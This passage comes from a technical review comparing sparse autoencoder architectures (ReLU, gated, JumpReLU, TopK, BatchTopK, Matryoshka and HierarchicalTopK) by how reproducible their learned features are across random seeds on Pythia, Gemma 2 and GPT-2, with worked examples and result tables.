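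A uniqueness theorem describes the solutions but does not show that training reaches them. Proving that requires following the weights from their random start. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) gives such a proof for a method called bias adaptation, which adjusts each latent's bias during training to keep its activations sparse without letting the latent die. The method uses no L1 penalty and no fixed $k$.

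They assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few features with non-negative coefficients, and they focus mainly on the case of more features than dimensions. Under further conditions on the data, they prove that bias adaptation recovers all the features. Non-negative coefficients suit an SAE better than the mix of positive and negative coefficients in Song and colleagues' synthetic data. The SAE also encodes and decodes each latent with the same weight vector, up to a scaling factor, so the latent's encoder and decoder directions cannot diverge.

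For language models, Chen and colleagues use a variant that, according to Gerasimov and colleagues, sorts latents into groups with different target activation frequencies. Chen and colleagues tested it on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and report that it learns more consistent features than the benchmark methods and achieves the best trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. In their summary of existing methods, they rate L1 SAEs as consistent across runs and TopK SAEs as inconsistent, citing Paulo and Belrose on TopK's sensitivity to the seed.

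The proof covers neither L1 nor TopK SAEs, so it does not settle which of them reproduces better across seeds. It shows that an SAE can recover the true features without an L1 penalty or a hard limit on active latents, at least when the data fit the model. Even then, an SAE that recovers every feature may not learn the same latents with every seed, because if it has more latents than features, the spare ones could differ between runs.

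## Whether JumpReLU and gated autoencoders behave like TopK or like ReLU

ReLU and TopK SAEs differ in several ways, including the L1 penalty, shrinkage, whether the number of active latents is fixed, and whether a latent's activation can jump. JumpReLU and gated SAEs combine these properties differently, so measuring their agreement across seeds can help show which properties affect it.

### How a gated SAE works

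The gated SAE comes from *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. A ReLU encoder uses one number both to decide whether a latent is active and to set its value, so a penalty that should only limit the number of active latents also lowers their values. The gated encoder computes a separate number for each job:

$$a_{\text{gate}} = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{gate}}, \qquad a_{\text{mag}} = e^{r} \odot W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{mag}}$$

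$$z = \mathbf{1}[a_{\text{gate}} > 0] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(a_{\text{mag}})$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entrywise multiplication. A latent is active only if its gate value is positive, and the magnitude path then sets its activation's size. Both paths share the same encoder directions and differ only in a scale $e^r$ and an offset for each latent, so the design adds only two parameters per latent.

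Suppose a gated latent has a gate offset of −0.2, a scale of 1 and a magnitude offset of 0. If an input contains 1.0 of the latent's direction, the gate value is 0.8, so the gate opens and the latent's value is 1.0. A ReLU latent with an offset of −0.2 would have a value of 0.8. If the input contains 0.15 of the direction, the gate value is −0.05, so the gated latent's value is 0.

The gate's output is either 0 or 1, so a small change in $a_{\text{gate}}$ usually has no effect on the reconstruction, and the reconstruction error gives the gate no gradient. The loss therefore has two extra terms that use the positive part of $a_{\text{gate}}$:

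$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathrm{ReLU}(a_{\text{gate}})\|_1 + \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(a_{\text{gate}}))\|_2^2$$

The L1 term pushes gate values down, and the last term pushes up those needed to reconstruct $x$ through a frozen copy of the decoder. Together, these two terms are the loss of an ordinary ReLU SAE, except that they send no gradient to the decoder. The decoder columns, which every agreement score compares, therefore learn only from the unpenalized reconstruction error. The penalty can still affect them indirectly by influencing which latents are active.

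The second reconstruction increases the compute for each training step by about 50%. The ReLU baseline had 50% more latents to compensate, but the gated SAE still needed only about half as many active latents to reconstruct comparably well.

### How a JumpReLU SAE works

A gated encoder's two paths share their directions, so it computes the same function as a single encoder with a JumpReLU activation. JumpReLU sets a pre-activation to zero if it is below a threshold $\theta$ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The latent in the example above has a threshold of 0.2.

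Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, kept the activation function but dropped the second path. Their SAE learns one threshold per latent and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_0$$

where $\|z\|_0$ is the number of active latents. Each active latent costs $\lambda$ whatever its value, so training has no reason to shrink the values.

In the worked example with four latents, the pre-activations are 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5. Suppose every threshold is 0.3 and $\lambda$ is 0.15. Three latents are active and the squared error is 0.01, so the loss is 0.01 + 3 × 0.15 = 0.46. Raising latent 3's threshold above 0.4 would switch that latent off and increase the error to 0.25. The loss would then be 0.25 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.55, so the lower threshold gives a lower loss on this input.

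Gradient descent cannot see this preference directly. Moving the threshold from 0.30 to 0.31 changes nothing on this input, so the gradient is zero. Averaged over many inputs, however, the loss does change, because a slightly higher threshold switches the latent off on a few of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the gradient of this average:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\,v_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \,\big|\, a_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i)$$

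The factor $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of the latent's pre-activations at the threshold. The bracket is the error that the latent removes when it is just barely active, minus the penalty $\lambda$ for keeping it active. If latent 3's threshold were 0.4 and all inputs were like this one, the bracket would be 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09. When the gradient is positive, a training step lowers the threshold, which keeps the latent active.

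Training estimates this gradient with a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an artificial derivative for one that is zero or undefined. Only inputs whose pre-activation falls within a small window around the threshold contribute to the estimate. Narrowing this window, whose width is called the bandwidth, makes the estimate less biased but noisier. Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose a bandwidth of 0.001 for activations scaled to a mean square of 1, and found that it worked well across models and layers.

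In a JumpReLU SAE, the L0 penalty gives no gradient to the encoder or decoder weights, so they are trained only to reconstruct, as in a TopK SAE. But as in a ReLU SAE, whether a latent is active depends only on its own pre-activation. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed at least as well as TopK SAEs with the same L0, and better than gated ones.

### Variants of TopK

BatchTopK applies the TopK rule to a whole batch. With $k = 2$ and two tokens, it keeps the four largest pre-activations overall. If the tokens have pre-activations (3.0, 1.2, 0.4) and (1.6, 1.4, 1.3), the first token keeps one latent and the second keeps three.

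HierarchicalTopK applies several sparsity budgets to the same dictionary. With budgets of 1 and 2, the loss on the worked example would include both the error of 2.65 from latent 1 alone and the error of 0.25 from latents 1 and 2 together. The strongest latent must therefore be useful without the second. Matryoshka BatchTopK nests dictionaries instead of budgets. A fixed group of latents must reconstruct the input by itself, and so must each larger group that contains it.

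| Design | Active latents per token | L1 penalty | Shrinkage | Output can jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Variable | Yes | Yes | No |
| TopK | Fixed | No | No | Yes |
| BatchTopK | Variable, with a fixed batch average | No | No | Yes |
| Gated | Variable | On the gate only | No | Yes |
| JumpReLU | Variable | No, L0 instead | No | Yes |

The JumpReLU row describes the original design. Gerasimov and colleagues say their JumpReLU SAEs include an "ℓ1-style" regularization term, so their training objective may differ from the original.

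### Scores on Pythia and Gemma

Song and colleagues trained all of these designs except HierarchicalTopK. The table gives the highest PW-MCC for each and the setting that produced it. The gated setting is the weight of the L1 penalty, and the JumpReLU setting is a target L0.

| Design | Pythia 160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.818 ($k = 20$) | 0.790 ($k = 80$) |
| BatchTopK | 0.766 ($k = 20$) | 0.740 ($k = 80$) |
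| Gated | 0.737 (0.06) | 0.703 (0.04) |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.627 ($k = 20$) | 0.584 ($k = 80$) |
| JumpReLU | 0.495 (40) | 0.741 (40) |
| ReLU | 0.474 (0.06) | 0.572 (0.03) |

Gated SAEs come fairly close to TopK in reproducibility on both models. They make up about three quarters of the gap between ReLU and TopK on Pythia and 60% of it on Gemma. They have an L1 penalty, so in these experiments the penalty does not by itself prevent dictionaries from reproducing across seeds. The best gated setting was inside the tested range on both models, so the range did not limit the scores.

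JumpReLU scores about the same as ReLU on Pythia and the same as BatchTopK on Gemma. Its score rises by 0.246 from Pythia to Gemma, while the other designs change by at most 0.1. Its best target L0 was 40 on both models, which is inside the tested range, so neither a change in the preferred sparsity nor a sweep that was too narrow explains the rise.

In Song and colleagues' experiments, the gated SAE, which has an L1 penalty, scores more than 0.1 higher on seed agreement than Matryoshka BatchTopK on both Gemma and Pythia, and 0.24 higher than JumpReLU on Pythia. Their conclusion from the Gemma results, that designs that control L0 directly consistently agree more than those with an L1 penalty, therefore does not hold as a general rule.

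Nesting the dictionaries also lowered agreement in these experiments. Matryoshka BatchTopK scored 0.14 below plain BatchTopK on Pythia and 0.16 below on Gemma. Song and colleagues don't discuss why. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Sophie Wang and others that found the opposite for a related design, in which increasingly large groups of latents, in a fixed order, must reconstruct the input. The effect of nesting may therefore depend on the number of groups or how training weights them.

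### Scores on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues compared most of these designs on GPT-2, with 16,384 latents throughout. These are their results for JumpReLU and the TopK family:

| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 62.4% | 4.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
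| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |

At an explained variance of 0.902, 60.2% of JumpReLU's latents are stable, compared with 49.9% of TopK's. JumpReLU also has a third as many unstable latents as TopK, but it needs 93 active latents per token, while TopK needs 80.

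JumpReLU's lead over TopK depends on the explained variance at which we compare them. At about 0.88, JumpReLU leads by 6 points. At 0.862, its stable fraction is about 62%, interpolated between its first two rows, which is the same as TopK's. JumpReLU's stable fraction barely changes as L0 triples, whereas TopK's falls by 12 points between $k = 32$ and $k = 80$. Choosing JumpReLU over TopK would therefore not improve stability for a very sparse SAE on GPT-2.

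ReLU remains well ahead of both. At an explained variance of 0.856, 76.4% of its latents are stable, about 14 percentage points more than JumpReLU would have at the same explained variance. JumpReLU's share of stable latents stayed between those of ReLU and TopK at every cosine threshold that Gerasimov and colleagues tried.

Paulo and Belrose found that gated and ReLU SAEs both overlapped more across seeds than TopK SAEs on GPT-2. They do not rank gated against ReLU in their text, and they did not test JumpReLU. They also cite a benchmark in which JumpReLU and TopK SAEs showed more feature splitting than ReLU SAEs. In feature splitting, several specific latents replace one general latent. This could plausibly lower agreement between seeds, because an SAE can divide up a concept in more than one way.

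### JumpReLU lies between the other two

JumpReLU scores between ReLU and TopK on all three language models, although ReLU scores lowest on Pythia and Gemma and highest on GPT-2. JumpReLU is closer to TopK on Gemma and GPT-2, and closer to ReLU on Pythia. Its score is 77% of the way from ReLU's to TopK's on Gemma, 66% on GPT-2 (comparing SAEs with an L0 of about 60), and 6% on Pythia. These percentages are only roughly comparable because the measures differ.

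The hard limit on active latents cannot explain this pattern alone, although Gerasimov and colleagues suspect it is the main source of seed dependence. HierarchicalTopK is an exception on GPT-2, and on Gemma, JumpReLU has no such limit but agrees across seeds exactly as well as BatchTopK.

JumpReLU's lead over TopK on GPT-2 can't come from letting the number of active latents vary between tokens, because BatchTopK also does this and nearly ties with TopK. The regularization term in Gerasimov and colleagues' JumpReLU SAEs is a more likely cause, as they suggest. If it is a true L1 penalty, their JumpReLU SAE is essentially a ReLU SAE with a threshold added. In that case, adding the threshold raised explained variance from 0.833 to 0.884 at an L0 of about 60, but lowered the stable fraction from 81.0% to 62.0%. This would fit Paulo and Belrose's idea that jumps in the output make runs diverge,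 although the two SAEs may also differ in the strength of the penalty.

The gated results are evidence against a simple version of that idea. A gated SAE's output jumps when a gate opens, yet on GPT-2 gated SAEs overlapped more than TopK ones. But a gated latent, unlike a TopK latent, can switch on without switching another off. The two extra loss terms also give the gate a smooth gradient, so training can adjust it without needing a gradient through the jump.

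### Why JumpReLU might fail on Pythia

On Pythia, gated and TopK SAEs agree well across seeds, while JumpReLU and ReLU SAEs agree poorly. No property in the table of designs separates these pairs. Gated and ReLU SAEs both use an L1 penalty, only ReLU SAEs have shrinkage, all but ReLU SAEs have outputs that jump, and only TopK SAEs fix the number of active latents.

A gated SAE with shared directions can compute exactly the same functions as a JumpReLU SAE. If Song and colleagues used shared directions, as is recommended for gated SAEs, their scores of 0.737 and 0.495 on Pythia come from two versions of the same architecture, and the difference must come from training.

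Dead latents were more common in the JumpReLU and ReLU SAEs than in the other pair. Song and colleagues also plotted the similarity of matched JumpReLU latents against how often the latents activate, and saw two clusters, which they think may be subpopulations that differ in consistency. If the live JumpReLU latents on Pythia agreed as well as the whole JumpReLU dictionary does on Gemma, and the dead ones matched at chance, about 38% of the dictionary (6,300 latents) would have to be dead to explain the Pythia score. Song and colleagues don't publish a dead-latent count to check this against, and they report only final scores for Gemma, so we can't tell whether JumpReLU improved there because fewer latents died.

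The GPT-2 results, which come from a training recipe with the auxiliary loss, fit this explanation. At most 4.9% of Gerasimov and colleagues' JumpReLU latents (about 800) are unstable, so few can have died early.

JumpReLU loses latents differently from ReLU. A ReLU latent is silent when its pre-activation is negative, but a JumpReLU latent is silent whenever its pre-activation is below a positive threshold. While the latent is silent, only its threshold can get a gradient from the main loss, and only if a pre-activation falls within a small window around that threshold. With a bandwidth of 0.001, a latent whose pre-activations always stay more than 0.0005 below its threshold gets no gradient.

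The initial threshold could therefore matter a lot. If it is high, many latents start out inactive, and the others get most of the training. How quickly the thresholds can correct this depends on the bandwidth. Suppose a latent's feature appears in 100 tokens per million, with pre-activations spread evenly over a range of width 1. About one token in 10 million then falls inside the window, or 50 in a run of 500 million tokens. Pre-activations on other tokens could also fall inside it, but the thresholds of rare latents may still barely move from their starting values.

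This explanation is speculative. Song and colleagues' training tables list neither the initial threshold nor the bandwidth. They scaled the activations and phased in the JumpReLU penalty over 5,000 steps, both of which should help. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that one bandwidth works well across models, which also counts against the explanation. However, their main comparisons measured reconstruction and interpretability, and a bandwidth that reconstructs well may not give the most repeatable dictionary. Varying the initial threshold and bandwidth on Pythia, and counting dead latents each time, would test both explanations together.

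Shrinkage is a weaker explanation, because JumpReLU does not have it and still scores poorly on Pythia. It doesn't explain the gated results well either. On Gemma, gating raised the ReLU score by 0.13, while p-annealing, which also aims to reduce shrinkage, barely changed it.

Evidence from JumpReLU SAEs trained by other groups would help to show whether Pythia is the exception. Google's Gemma Scope, a large public collection of JumpReLU SAEs, can't be used for this because its SAEs share a seed.
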